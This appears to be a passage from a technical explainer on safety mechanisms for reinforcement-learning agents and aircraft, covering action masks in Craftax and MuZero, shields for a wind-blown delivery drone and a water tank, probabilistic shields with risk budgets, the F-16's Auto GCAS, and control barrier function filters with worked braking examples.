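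Zabounidis and colleagues found that scores collapsed when agents trained with a mask played without it. In Craftax, all three types of network scored about −0.9 without the mask, compared with 30 to 46 with it. In the door-opening game, scores fell from about 1 to between 0.1 and 0.3. One possible reason the studies differ is that the μRTS mask covered only two of the eight choices, so those agents had to learn the other six for themselves.

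Masking sets the gradient for invalid actions to zero, so training does not teach the network where those actions are invalid. Zabounidis and colleagues compared a masked network's internal features in states where an action was valid with those in states where it was not. The correlation was between about 0.8 and 1, so the network barely distinguished the two kinds of state.

Zabounidis and colleagues added a classifier to the network so that the agent could later act without the true mask. While the agent trains with the true mask, the classifier learns to predict which actions are valid, and its predictions can then replace the mask. The version that worked best gave more weight to errors that would change the agent's behaviour. In Craftax, the strongest network scored 48.8 with the true mask and 43.2 with the predicted one. Zabounidis and colleagues report a loss of 2 percent because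 they compare 43.2 with the unmasked agent's 43.9. Compared with the same agent using the true mask, the loss is about 11 percent, even though they report that the predictors were 99 percent accurate.

A mask that enforces a safety rule therefore does not teach the agent to avoid the actions it blocks. If the mask fails, the agent may choose a forbidden action as readily as any other. This is a reason to combine a mask with a penalty, as Krasowski and colleagues did.

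### AlphaZero and MuZero

AlphaZero's network suggests moves, and the program chooses one by running a Monte Carlo tree search. The search simulates possible continuations from the current position, concentrating on moves that the network rates highly and that have led to good positions so far. During training, it ran 800 simulations for each move. The search uses the rules of the game to determine the position after each move and the legal replies, so AlphaZero applies its mask at every position in the tree.

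DeepMind's later program MuZero learned its own model instead. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, describe three networks. One turns the current board into a hidden state, which is a list of numbers. Another takes a hidden state and an action and predicts the next hidden state and the reward. The last takes a hidden state and predicts good moves and the likely result. The differences from AlphaZero are:

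| What the search needs | AlphaZero | MuZero |
|---|---|---|
| The position after a move | Calculated from the rules | A hidden state predicted by the network |
| Which moves are legal | A mask at every point in the tree | A mask only at the root, which is the current position |
| The end of the game | The search stops and uses the actual result | The search can continue past the end |

Nothing prevents an illegal move inside MuZero's search tree. In Go, the search can place a stone on an occupied point, and the model will still predict a next state. Schrittwieser and colleagues say the search can do without a legality check there because the network quickly learns not to suggest moves that never occur in its training games.

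A low probability from the network is usually enough to keep MuZero's search from trying an illegal move. The search picks the action with the highest sum of its average value, which is between 0 and 1, and an exploration bonus proportional to the probability the network gave it. With MuZero's constants, after 100 visits to a point in the tree, the bonus for an untried action is about 12.6 times that probability. A move with a probability of 0.2 gets a bonus of about 2.5, so the search tries it early. An illegal move with a probability of 0.0001 gets a bonus of about 0.001, so the search will hardly ever try it.

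This protection depends on the search following the network's move predictions. Other kinds of search may explore moves that the network rates as unlikely, so the agent in *Assessing Policy, Loss and Planning Combinations in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) learns to predict legal actions directly.

MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it at Go. Schrittwieser and colleagues describe MuZero as playing without knowledge of the rules. However, the game still supplied the list of legal moves at the root of the search tree, which guarantees that MuZero never plays an illegal move. Illegal moves deeper in the tree can only distort its evaluation of the legal ones.

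Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, trained MuZero with an extra network that turns hidden states back into pictures of the game. The pictures became less accurate the further ahead the model predicted. They matched the real game fairly well in Go and Gomoku (five in a row), but in three Atari games they stayed close for only about five steps, which is how far ahead the model predicts during training. MuZero still played well, although very large search trees weakened its play. Guei and colleagues conclude that the search corrects many of the model's errors.

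A rule about the consequences of actions would be harder to enforce in MuZero. The mask at the root of the search can exclude an action, but enforcing a rule such as "the paper is always on disk or on tape" requires checking the states the plan would pass through. MuZero's hidden states only have to support good predictions of rewards, moves and results, so they need not record whether the paper is still in either place. AlphaZero's search has an exact position at every point, so a program could test the rule at each one.

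### Where the mask comes from

The rules of chess provide a perfect mask with almost no extra work, because the program that runs the game already has to determine which moves are legal. Other masks take more work. According to *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (2025), designers either write masks by hand or train a model to produce them, and use them to exclude irrelevant, unavailable or unsafe actions. A drone's shield calculates its mask from a safety rule and a model of the surroundings, a language model can mask the words a grammar excludes, and an aircraft's controls need a mask over continuous ranges.

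The Craftax mask combines the two kinds of exclusion. Zabounidis and colleagues wrote it by hand, copying the conditions in the game's code, such as the eight-monster requirement for "descend". They also counted catastrophic actions as invalid, so the mask stops the player from walking into lava. The game allows that move, so in the terms used here it is forbidden, not invalid, and they had to decide to exclude it. If they had missed a kind of dangerous terrain, the game would have let the player walk into it.

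Working out a mask can also cost more than the rest of the task. Reboul and colleagues give the example of a building design that a program refines step by step, where checking whether one change meets the project's constraints may take long simulations. A program could learn the mask by trying actions instead, and they calculate what that costs in a simplified setting. An invalid action ends the attempt with no further reward, and each try reveals exactly how far the action was from being valid. Even with such clear feedback, they prove that in some problems any algorithm must expect to lose at least

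(H/4) × min(T, d − 1)

in total reward, where H is the number of steps in an attempt, T is the number of attempts and d measures how many independent facts determine the mask. With 20 steps, 100 attempts and d = 101, the loss is at least 500, when the most that any single attempt can earn is 20.

In that setting a mistake only reduces the reward, but an agent that learned a mask for forbidden actions this way would have to take some of those actions.

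A mask can also exclude every action. A chess program never has to choose in that situation, because the game ends when a player has no legal move. But a warehouse cart that is moving too fast to stop may have no safe action left. If a mask gives all four actions in Huang and Ontañón's example a score of −100,000,000, the scores are equal again, and softmax gives each forbidden action a probability of 0.25.

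## A delivery drone behind a shield

A mask that checks only one move ahead can let an agent reach a state where every action is unsafe. A shield checks further ahead, using a model to find the states from which the agent can still keep the safety rule, and blocks any action that could take the agent out of them. Könighofer and colleagues explain the method with a drone that has to deliver a package without hitting a building, while the wind sometimes pushes it off course.

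### A game against the wind

The model divides the airspace into a grid with columns 1 to 6 and rows A to F, and each cell is a state. At each step the drone tries to move one cell north, east, south or west. The wind blows from the southwest, so a move north from cell 4A ends in 4B with probability p and in 5B with probability 1 − p. This kind of model is called a Markov decision process. It gives the probability of each outcome of each action, and these probabilities depend only on the current state.

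The simplest shield ignores the probabilities and treats the wind as an opponent that can pick either outcome of every move. This turns the model into a safety game, which the drone wins if it never enters an unsafe state. Könighofer and colleagues give two reasons for planning against the worst case. There may be too little data to estimate the probabilities, or the drone may share the airspace with something hostile.

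Suppose a building fills cells 5A to 5D and the drone can fly only north or east. A move north from 2A ends in 2B, or in 3B if the wind diverts the drone. A move east from 2A ends in 3A or 3B.

### Working backwards from the building

A state is dangerous if the wind can force a crash from it, whatever the drone does. To find these states, the algorithm starts with D₀, the set of unsafe cells, and repeats the step

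Dₖ₊₁ = Dₖ ∪ {s : every action in s has some outcome in Dₖ}

until it finds no new ones. With the building in column 5, this takes four rounds:

| Round | Cells added | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4A, 4B, 4C | East hits the building, and the wind can turn north into a crash |
| 2 | 3A, 3B | Either move can end in 4A, 4B or 4C |
| 3 | 2A | Either move can end in 3A or 3B |
| 4 | none | Every other cell has a move that avoids all the cells above |

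Cell 4D is next to the building but not dangerous, because a move north from there ends in 4E or 5E, and both are clear.

The states that are neither unsafe nor dangerous form the winning region. In each of these states, the shield allows an action only if all its outcomes lie in the winning region. Each state in the region always has at least one such action, because a state without one would be dangerous. The computing time grows in proportion to the size of the game graph.

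In cell 1A the shield allows only north, because a move east could end in 2A. From 2A the drone could fly north three times and be blown through 3B and 4C into the building at 5D. The shield therefore forbids a move that could lead to a crash three moves later. A mask that blocked only moves that could immediately hit the building would let the drone reach 4C, where both moves can hit it.

Which cells are dangerous also depends on what the drone can do. If it could always hover in place despite the wind, it would have a safe action in every cell outside the building, and the algorithm would add no cells in the first round.

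### Rules that involve time

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues brought shields to reinforcement learning in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017). Some of them had earlier built shields for reactive systems, programs that respond continuously to inputs. In one of their examples, an agent opens and closes the inlet valve of a 100-litre hot-water tank. Each second, 1 to 2 litres flow in if the valve is open, and 0 to 1 litres flow out whether it is open or closed. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must stay in each new position for at least three seconds to limit wear.

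The shield needs both the water level and the time since the valve last moved to determine which actions are safe. Alshiekh and colleagues turn the rule into an automaton, a small machine whose state records the relevant part of the past, and combine it with the model of the tank. The shield's algorithm solves the resulting 602-state game the same way it solves the drone's grid.

The solution forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres. Once open, the valve must stay open for three seconds, which can add 6 litres, and the highest safe level in the model is 99 litres. Similarly, the shield keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4 litres, because once the valve closes, the tank could lose 3 litres before the valve can open again.

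### Before or after the agent's choice

In cell 1A, a pre-shield gives the drone's agent north as its only option. A post-shield lets the agent propose east, then replaces that action with north. Both prevent the same crashes but affect learning differently.

A pre-shield leaves the final choice to the agent. It is easy to add to learning algorithms that accept an action mask, but hard to add to others. A post-shield works with almost any agent, including one that has finished training, but it can slow exploration because the agent doesn't get to try the actions that the shield replaces. It can also lead the learning algorithm to credit the wrong action for a reward. For example, if the agent proposes east, the shield flies north and the package arrives, the algorithm may credit east. Könighofer and colleagues recommend crediting the action that the drone carried out.

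The designer must still decide what the agent should learn when the shield replaces an unsafe action it proposed. In the two methods Alshiekh and colleagues describe, the agent either receives a penalty for the unsafe action or treats that action as though it had earned the replacement's reward. With the second method, the agent may keep proposing unsafe actions because the shield always replaces them with safe ones. Neither method guarantees that the trained agent avoids unsafe actions, so the shield has to stay in place after training.

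They also let the agent submit a ranked list of actions, from which the shield picks the first safe one. The agent can then learn about several actions in one step. They tested these ideas on five tasks:

| Task | Safety rule | Result with a shield |
|---|---|---|
| Robot on a 9×9 grid | Never hit a wall, and never stay on a bomb for more than two steps | No violations, and faster learning |
| Robot on a 15×9 grid | Never hit a wall or a moving opponent | No violations, but most versions found a suboptimal path |
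| Simulated car driving around a block | Never hit a wall | No crashes, while the unshielded car was still crashing at the end |
| *Seaquest*, an Atari submarine game | Surface before the oxygen runs out, but not early without rescued divers | No violations, and about the same score |
| Water tank | The rules above | The best policy, reached much sooner than without a shield |

Computing the shield took 2 seconds or less for the tasks with reported times. On the 15×9 grid, only the agent that ranked three actions and received no penalties found the best path. The agents that Krasowski and colleagues trained did better with penalties. Whether penalties help therefore probably depends on the task, but neither set of tests is broad enough to confirm this.

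Könighofer and colleagues tested a pre-shield on a drone that shares its grid with a second drone. The shield assumes the second drone is trying to cause a collision, so its guarantee against collisions holds however that drone behaves. Over five training runs, the shielded agent never collided and learned to deliver the package in a fraction of the time the unshielded agent took. The unshielded agent eventually learned to avoid collisions and earned a similar reward, but only after many violations. This was a favourable test for shielding because the hard part of the task was avoiding the other drone, which the shield did for the agent.

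Könighofer and colleagues note that shields can also slow learning, because visiting unsafe states sometimes helps an agent understand its task. If the shield never changes during training, the agent still faces an ordinary Markov decision process with some actions removed or replaced, so a learning algorithm guaranteed to converge on such problems keeps that guarantee.

### Accepting some risk

In the small example, the shield forbids flying east from 1A because the wind might then divert three moves in a row. If each diversion has a 5 percent chance, the chance of three in a row is 0.05³, or 1 in 8,000. A drone that avoids all such risks may have to take long detours or stay on the ground.

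A probabilistic shield permits some risk. It calculates x(s, h), the lowest probability of a crash within h steps that the drone can achieve from state s. This is 1 if s is unsafe. For any other state it is 0 when h = 0, and otherwise

x(s, h) = minₐ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) · x(s′, h − 1),

where P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′. The shield allows action a if the sum for that action is at most a threshold ε. With a 5 percent chance of diversion and a horizon of 20 steps, the lowest crash risks in the dangerous cells are:

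| Cell | Lowest crash risk |
|---|---|
| 2A | 0.0125% |
| 3B | 0.25% |
| 3A | 0.725% |
| 4C | 5% |
| 4B | 9.75% |
| 4A | 14.3% |

Flying east from 1A leads to 2A with probability 0.95, so its risk is about 0.012 percent, and a shield with ε = 0.03 allows it. Flying east from 3C has a risk of 0.95 × 5 percent = 4.75 percent, so a shield with ε = 0.03 blocks it, but one with ε = 0.05 allows it.

A probabilistic shield can run out of safe actions. With ε = 0.03, the shield lets the drone fly north from 3B, where the risk of that move is 0.25 percent. But the wind may carry the drone to 4C, where even the best move has a risk of 5 percent, so the shield blocks every move. Könighofer and colleagues say that designers need a fallback for such cases, such as landing, braking or taking the least risky action.

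The shield uses a limited horizon because even a very unlikely event will almost certainly happen if the drone flies forever. With an unlimited horizon, the shield would be almost as strict as one that allows no risk. The horizon might be the length of the mission, the battery life or the duration of an emergency procedure.

In their second experiment, the drone had to fly past buildings in a wind whose direction varied from cell to cell, with a 5 percent chance of displacement. The shields had a horizon of 20 steps:

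| Shield | Path learned | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | The shortest and narrowest, close to the buildings | The most violations |
| ε = 0.05 or 0.03 | Between the buildings, slightly further from them | Fewer violations, faster learning and the highest reward |
| ε = 0 | A long detour around a building | The fewest violations, but a lower final reward |

The shields that allowed a small amount of risk did better than both no shield and a ban on all risk. Both drone experiments used simulated grid worlds that the researchers could describe fully, so they do not show how the shields perform when the model is wrong.

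### Risks that add up

The threshold does not limit the total risk of a flight. Könighofer and colleagues illustrate this with a four-step journey. At each step the agent can take action A, which is safe, or action B, which leads to a bad state with probability 0.1. The total probability of reaching a bad state during the journey must not exceed 0.1, so the agent may take B at most once.

Their shield allows B at the first step because the agent could take A from then on, which would keep the total at 0.1. If the agent survives, the shield makes the same calculation at the second step and allows B again. An agent that takes B at all four steps reaches a bad state with probability 1 − 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.34, more than three times the limit.

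Könighofer and colleagues chose this design deliberately. A shield that allowed B only once would forbid an action because of an earlier risk that did no harm, and they describe such methods as conservative and hard to compute. A shield that never allowed B would work in this example, but a shield that strict would often forbid every action in other problems.

Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, limit the total by adding a risk budget to the state. Each state s carries a number q, the highest crash probability still allowed from there. With every action, the agent also chooses the budget q(s′) for each state that might follow, subject to two conditions:

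- Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) · q(s′) ≤ q(s), so the average budget cannot grow.
- q(s′) must be at least the lowest risk achievable from s′, which is 1 for a bad state.

In the four-step journey the agent starts with a budget of 0.1. If it takes B, the first condition becomes 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × q ≤ 0.1, so the next state has a budget of 0 and the shield allows only A from then on. If it takes A first, it can keep the whole 0.1 for later. The average budget never rises and a crash counts as 1, so the chance of a crash cannot exceed the starting budget. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that this holds during and after training, and that the best policy under the shield is also the best of all policies that respect the limit, provided the shield knows the lowest achievable risks exactly.

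They tested the method in six simulated environments with limits between 0.001 and 0.05. The largest, a version of Pacman with one ghost, had more than 100,000 states. The shielded agent stayed within the limit throughout training and earned more reward than two standard methods that learn to respect a limit, one of which adjusts a penalty during training. It learned more slowly than an agent with no safety rule, especially when crossing a bridge beside lava, where the quickest route was too risky.

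The budget works because the agent has to plan with it. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) proves that a shield that only watches an unfamiliar agent cannot do as well. In their example, a random event sends the agent left or right with equal probability. On each side it can choose a safe action or one that certainly ends in a bad state, and the total risk must not exceed 0.5. An agent that is reckless on only one side, whichever it is, meets the limit, but an agent that is reckless on both sides always reaches a bad state.

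If the agent goes left and proposes the reckless action, the shield cannot observe what the agent would have done on the right. If the shield blocks the action, it interferes with an agent that may be within the limit. If it allows the action, it must block the reckless one on the right, which interferes with a different acceptable agent. No shield can therefore both guarantee the limit and never interfere with an acceptable agent. With a limit of zero, this conflict disappears because a single reckless choice on either side breaks the rule.

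Heck and colleagues offer several compromises:

- An optimistic shield assumes that the agent would have acted as safely as possible on the paths it did not take. It would block the second use of B in the four-step journey, but it allows the reckless action on both sides of the fork, so it cannot guarantee the limit.
- A pessimistic shield assumes the worst about the other paths. It guarantees the limit, but in their tests it allowed the same actions as a shield that takes no avoidable risk.
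- A constructed shield starts by allowing only the safest actions. After each run it considers the choices that the agent proposed, and permits each one if the worst possible total stays within the limit.

At the fork, the constructed shield permits whichever reckless action the agent proposes first and always blocks the other, so an early choice of little value can use up the allowance for a better one. The shield may expand its permissions only between runs. Expanding them during a run would permit the reckless action on the left in runs that go left and the one on the right in runs that go right, making the total risk 1. Constructed shields allowed much more than the other shields that guarantee the limit, but they can need large records of past behaviour.

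### When the model is wrong or incomplete

All of these guarantees assume that the model is right. In the game that Alshiekh and colleagues solve, the shield wins automatically if the environment does something that the model rules out, because the shield only has to work in environments that fit the model. If the water tank gained 3 litres in one second, for example, the shield would stop restricting the valve.

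The model can be inexact as long as it includes everything the real environment can do. The tank's model gives only ranges for the flows, and the shield works for any flow within them. Wider ranges make the shield safer but also make it block more actions.

Probabilistic shields need more precise information. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues assume that the designer knows how the environment behaves wherever safety is concerned, which they call a strong assumption. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a shield that learns the probabilities and updates itself as new data arrives. To collect useful data, the agent sometimes has to try actions that the current shield blocks, so there is a trade-off between safety and exploration. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers agents that learn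 only from a fixed set of past data. A robust calculation gives each probability a range and assumes the worst value in it. If the data suggested that the wind diverts between 3 and 8 percent of moves, the risk of flying north from 4C would count as 8 percent.

The drone may also not know which state it is in. Könighofer and colleagues say finding good policies under partial observation is hard, and some versions of the problem are undecidable, meaning no algorithm can solve every case. A shield can still keep the drone safe by being stricter than necessary. For example, if the drone cannot tell whether it is in 1A or 1B, the shield can allow only north, which is safe in both cells, even though east is also safe in 1B.

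The number of states is another limit. Könighofer and colleagues report that current methods can handle billions of states, but that real applications may need far more. Designers can leave anything that does not affect safety out of the model, such as the temperature or the drone's destination. In the Pacman test, the shield's model left out the coins. Each coin would have doubled the number of states, because it can be present or gone. An aircraft's speed and height vary continuously, so its shield needs either a fine grid of values or a different kind of calculation.

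### Rules that change during the flight

A drone may discover a building that was not in its model. Recomputing the shield takes time, and preparing one in advance for every possible arrangement of obstacles is usually impossible. In *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications*, Corsi, Mallik and colleagues (2025) consider a robot that can see only a small square around itself. They divide the square into 400 cells, any of which may contain an obstacle, so there are 2⁴⁰⁰ possible rules about which cells to avoid.

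Their method computes 400 shields in advance, one for an obstacle in each cell. When the robot sees several obstacles, it combines the corresponding shields by keeping only the actions that all of them allow. This may leave some states with no allowed action. For example, if one shield allows only north in a cell and another allows only east, that cell becomes dangerous. The method therefore repeats the backward calculation, but with far fewer actions left to check.

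Because obstacles may also lie just outside the robot's view, Corsi and colleagues treat everything beyond the visible square as a wall. If the shield for the new view has no safe action in the robot's current position, the robot keeps using the old shield, which guaranteed that it could stay inside the old square. Their proof assumes that the obstacles don't move, so it would not cover a second drone.

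In 70 simulated navigation problems at each of three grid resolutions, the robot never hit an obstacle. Preparing the shields took about 3 to 19 minutes, depending on the resolution. Updating them took from a fraction of a second to a few seconds per step, up to five times faster than computing a new shield. But the simulated robot chose a new action every 0.1 seconds, so updates that take seconds would be too slow for a real robot working at that rate. The robot also sometimes got stuck, which did not break the safety rule.

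## An aircraft that takes control before it hits the ground

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on the US Air Force's F-16 fighters works like a post-shield for a human pilot. It leaves the pilot in control until the aircraft is about to hit the ground, then flies a recovery manoeuvre itself.

In May 2016 a student pilot passed out over Arizona while turning at nearly nine times the force of gravity. His F-16 dived from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 feet in less than ten seconds, while his instructor called on the radio for him to recover. The jet's automatic ground collision avoidance system (Auto GCAS) rolled it upright and pulled it out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) uses this rescue to introduce run-time assurance, a term for any mechanism that monitors a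 controller, human or machine, and changes its commands only when safety requires it.

### One escape, tested continuously

The system uses a single manoeuvre, a roll to wings level followed by a 5 g pull-up. It continuously predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a terrain profile built from onboard elevation data. According to Thuloweit's *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor*, the autopilot starts the recovery when the predicted path touches the profile, and keeps pulling up until the aircraft is sure to clear the ground. According to Shapiro's *Point of Recovery*, the system first prompts the pilot to act and returns control afterwards.

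The drone's shield considers every possible escape, but Auto GCAS tests only whether its one manoeuvre would still clear the ground. If the prediction is right, this test is enough to keep an escape open at every moment, and the onboard computer has to simulate only one path. The system is less permissive as a result, because it pulls the aircraft up even when the pilot could have escaped by turning along a valley.

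A system that took over too often would be useless to fighter pilots, who fly low on purpose. The designers therefore ranked three requirements in this order:

1. Do no harm. The system must not activate during aerial refuelling, when the aircraft is flying too slowly, or when a subsystem it depends on has failed. The pilot can interrupt any recovery.
2. Do not interfere. The system must not activate during landings, and the pilot can turn it off.
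3. Prevent collisions.

Hobbs and colleagues acknowledge that putting collision prevention last seems odd, but they say this order was critical to pilots' acceptance of the system. One pilot told researchers that a single false recovery would probably lead pilots to switch it off.

In 1995, researchers tested how late an automatic recovery must start to avoid interrupting the pilot. They had pilots fly towards the ground at various speeds and angles and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable, then measured how much longer each pilot could have waited and still just missed the ground. From the results they set a limit of 1.5 seconds. If Auto GCAS starts a recovery with less than 1.5 seconds to spare, an alert pilot would already have pulled up.

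In tests that ended in 2010, the system made 1,670 automatic recoveries over 103 flights without a failure, according to Shapiro. The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) page *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. The page is undated, but an earlier AFRL count was 10 aircraft and 11 pilots, with the latest rescue in July 2020. The Aviationist's *U.S. Air Force Credits AGCAS For Saving F-22s And Their Pilots* (2022) puts the total at 12 F-16s and three F-22s, after the Air Force Safety Center disclosed the F-22 rescues for the first time. In 2026 the U.S. Air Force was still expanding and upgrading the F-16 system, according to its *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026).

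### Control barrier functions

Auto GCAS switches from the pilot's command to its own all at once. That suits an emergency, but a car that intervened only by braking at full force would be unpleasant to ride in. An abrupt filter can also switch back and forth between the two commands near the limit, which wears out machinery. Many safety filters avoid both problems by changing the command gradually as the system nears the limit.

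The filter needs a measure of how close the danger is, and distance alone isn't enough. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and heading toward it at 100 miles per hour. The car hasn't hit the wall yet, but no brakes can stop it in time, so it is in the same situation as the drone in a dangerous cell.

Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, describe a measure that takes the future into account. They model a machine as

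dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u,

where x is the state, u is the control signal, f describes how the state changes without any control, and g describes the effect of the control. A control barrier function h assigns a number to each state. The number is zero or more in the safe states and negative in all others. In every state, at least one available control must satisfy

dh/dt ≥ −αh,

where α is a positive constant. (Ames and colleagues also allow α to be a more general increasing function of h.)

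The condition limits how fast the safety margin can shrink. With α = 1 per second, a margin of 5 metres can shrink at no more than 5 metres per second, and a margin of 1 metre at no more than 1 metre per second. When the margin is zero, it cannot shrink at all. It follows that h(t) ≥ h(0)e^(−αt), so a margin that starts above zero stays above zero.

To interfere as little as possible, the filter looks for the permitted control closest to the one that the planner proposed, u_plan. This is a quadratic program, meaning that it minimises a squared distance subject to linear limits:

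minimise ½‖u − u_plan‖² over u, subject to dh/dt ≥ −αh.

The limit is linear in u because dh/dt = ∇h·f(x) + ∇h·g(x)u, where ∇h lists the slope of h in each direction. A computer can solve such a problem at every control step. Ames and colleagues prove that any sufficiently smooth controller that obeys the condition keeps the system in its safe set.

### Braking before a wall

Suppose a car is d = 30 metres from a wall, moving at v = 20 m/s, and can brake at up to 8 m/s². Its stopping distance is v²/(2 × 8) = 400/16 = 25 metres. A suitable barrier function is the distance left over after a full stop:

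h = d − v²/16 = 30 − 25 = 5 metres.

If the car's acceleration is u, the distance falls at 20 m/s and the stopping distance changes at vu/8 = 2.5u. The condition with α = 1 per second is therefore

−20 − 2.5u ≥ −5, or u ≤ −6 m/s².

If the planner asks to accelerate at 1 m/s², the filter makes the car brake at 6 m/s². If the planner asks to brake at 7 m/s², the filter changes nothing. For other distances at the same speed, the limits are:

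| Distance to wall | Margin h | Highest acceleration allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 60 m | 35 m | 6 m/s² |
| 45 m | 20 m | 0 |
| 40 m | 15 m | −2 m/s² |
| 30 m | 5 m | −6 m/s² |
| 25 m | 0 | −8 m/s² |

The car can hold its speed until it is 45 metres away, then has to brake harder as it gets closer. A larger α delays the braking. With α = 4 per second, the car could still hold its speed at 30 metres, but half a second later it would have to brake at nearly 7 m/s². As α grows, the filter behaves more like Auto GCAS, which intervenes only at the last moment.

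The filter's calculation does not depend on how the planner arrived at its request, so the planner could be a person, a neural network or a faulty program. Hobbs and colleagues point out that engineers therefore only have to verify the filter, and that verifying it does not get harder as the planner changes or becomes more complex.

The filter's safety depends on the choice of h. If a designer used the distance d as the barrier function, the condition would be −20 ≥ −30, which doesn't include the acceleration. The filter would allow any request until the car was 20 metres from the wall, when the condition would fail. Even at full braking, the car would then hit the wall at about 9 m/s. The stopping distance in h prevents this because it accounts for the limit on the brakes. At h = 0 the filter requires braking at exactly 8 m/s², which the car can deliver.

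### Projecting, replacing and masking a continuous action

The quadratic program is an example of projection. A filter could also use replacement or an action mask, which a finite list of actions makes simple but a continuous range does not. In the braking example, suppose the planner can request any acceleration from −8 to 3 m/s², and the filter allows only −8 to −6. The methods treat its requests differently:

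| Method | Planner requests 1 m/s² | Planner requests −7 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement with full braking | −8 | −7 |
| Projection | −6 | −7 |
| Masking by rescaling | −6.4 | −7.8 |

Here the mask rescales the planner's whole range of requests to fit the permitted range, so a request for −8 still produces −8, but a request for 3 produces −6. The planner can choose any safe acceleration but no unsafe ones. Unlike the other methods, rescaling also changes requests that were already safe.

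These differences matter most when the planner is still learning. Under projection, every request above −6 produces the same braking, so the reward gives the agent no reason to prefer one over another. With rescaling, every request has a different effect, but the mask must describe the entire safe range before the agent chooses. That is easy for a single acceleration, but when a vehicle steers and brakes at once, the safe region may be hard to compute and harder to rescale. Replacement needs only a test of whether an action is safe and one safe action to fall back on.

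Krasowski and colleagues compared the three approaches on their pendulum and quadrotor tasks, and replacement performed best although it was the simplest to build. Both tasks involve only keeping something steady, so we can't tell from them which method would suit a car that also has to reach a destination. Other researchers have used projection and barrier functions during training. Kushwaha and colleagues describe a 2018 safety layer that projects a learning agent's actions to keep a robot within its torque limits, and a 2019 method that combines reinforcement learning with control barrier functions.

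### Finding the safe region

For the car, one line of algebra gives the safe region. For more complicated machines, engineers can calculate it with Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, the continuous counterpart of the algorithm that found the drone's winning region. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, 2017) describes the method as a game in which one player steers the machine away from unsafe states and the other pushes it towards them, as wind or another vehicle might. The opponent can respond instantly to each control, so the result holds in the worst case.

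Let g(x) be the distance from state x to the nearest unsafe state, with a minus sign if x is itself unsafe. In a simplified version with short time steps, the calculation starts with V₀ = g and repeats

Vₖ₊₁(x) = min{ g(x), maxₐ min_b Vₖ(x′) },

where a is the control, b is the disturbance and x′ is the state that they lead to. Vₖ(x) is the closest the machine comes to the unsafe states within k steps if both players do their best. If it is negative, the disturbance can force the machine into an unsafe state, so x belongs to the continuous version of the drone's dangerous cells. As the time steps shrink, the repeated calculation turns into a partial differential equation. Its solution gives both the safe region and the control that keeps the machine inside it.

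In one of Bansal and colleagues' examples, a state is unsafe if two aircraft are less than five miles apart. The calculation finds all the positions and headings from which the second aircraft could get that close, however well the first one flies.

To solve the equation, a computer usually stores V at every point of a grid. The number of points multiplies with each new variable, so the cost grows exponentially. The table shows what happens with 100 values per variable, using models from Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, for the last three rows:

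| Model | Variables | Grid points |
|---|---|---|
| Car approaching a wall | 2 | 10,000 |
| Aircraft flying with level wings | 3 | 1 million |
| Aircraft that can also turn | 8 | 10¹⁶ |
| Quadrotor | 13 | 10²⁶ |

One copy of V for the turning aircraft would fill 40 petabytes at four bytes per point. A grid with only 20 values per variable would still have about 26 billion points, and each would cover a wide range of speeds or angles.

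Bansal and colleagues describe ways to reduce the computation. Some systems split into parts with fewer variables, which a computer can solve separately. If the machine's equations are linear, another method can calculate V at a single state in real time without a grid.

### A barrier filter on a fighter jet

Singletary and colleagues avoid the grid in the same way as Auto GCAS, by simulating an escape. They choose a backup manoeuvre and a small set of states that are known to be safe once the aircraft reaches them. From the current state, their program simulates the manoeuvre for T seconds and records the smallest safety margin along the way. The result is

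h_I(x) = min{ lowest value of h along the simulated path, h_b at its end },

where h_b measures whether the path ends in the safe set. If h_I is zero or more, the aircraft can still escape. This region is smaller than the one that the full calculation would find, because it includes only states from which this particular manoeuvre works.

A standard barrier filter would then solve a quadratic program, which requires the slopes of h_I in all eight variables. Because that is slow to compute, Singletary and colleagues mix the two commands instead:

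u = (1 − λ) u_pilot + λ u_backup, with λ = e^(−β max{0, h_I}).

With β = 1, the backup's share λ is 5 percent at a margin of 3, 50 percent at a margin of 0.7 and 100 percent at zero. The mixture always stays within the aircraft's control limits, because any command between two feasible commands is also feasible. However, it is not always the safe command closest to the pilot's input, and the filter alters that input slightly even when there is no danger.

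Researchers tested the filter, called Guardrails, on a modified F-16 at Edwards Air Force Base in September 2024. The backup manoeuvre was a level 180-degree turn. In 14 tests over five flights, a pilot deliberately tried to break altitude and g-force limits and to cross a geofence (a line the aircraft must not cross). The researchers believe this was the first use of a barrier-function controller on a full-size fixed-wing aircraft.

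In the altitude test, the pilot tried to climb through a ceiling of 22,700 feet and dive through a floor of 18,700 feet, and the aircraft stayed between them. Guardrails never took full control in that test, and it quickly returned control when the pilot turned away from a limit. In a geofence test, it turned the jet parallel to the boundary, then resisted about 25 seconds of aggressive attempts to roll back towards it.

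In some of the 14 tests, the measured g-force went a fraction of a g above the 4 g limit that the test was meant to enforce. The filter capped the command at 4 g, but the aircraft's response overshot the command, which the simple model of its controls did not predict. Singletary and colleagues count all 14 tests as successes despite these violations. They suggest a lower cap or a more detailed model.

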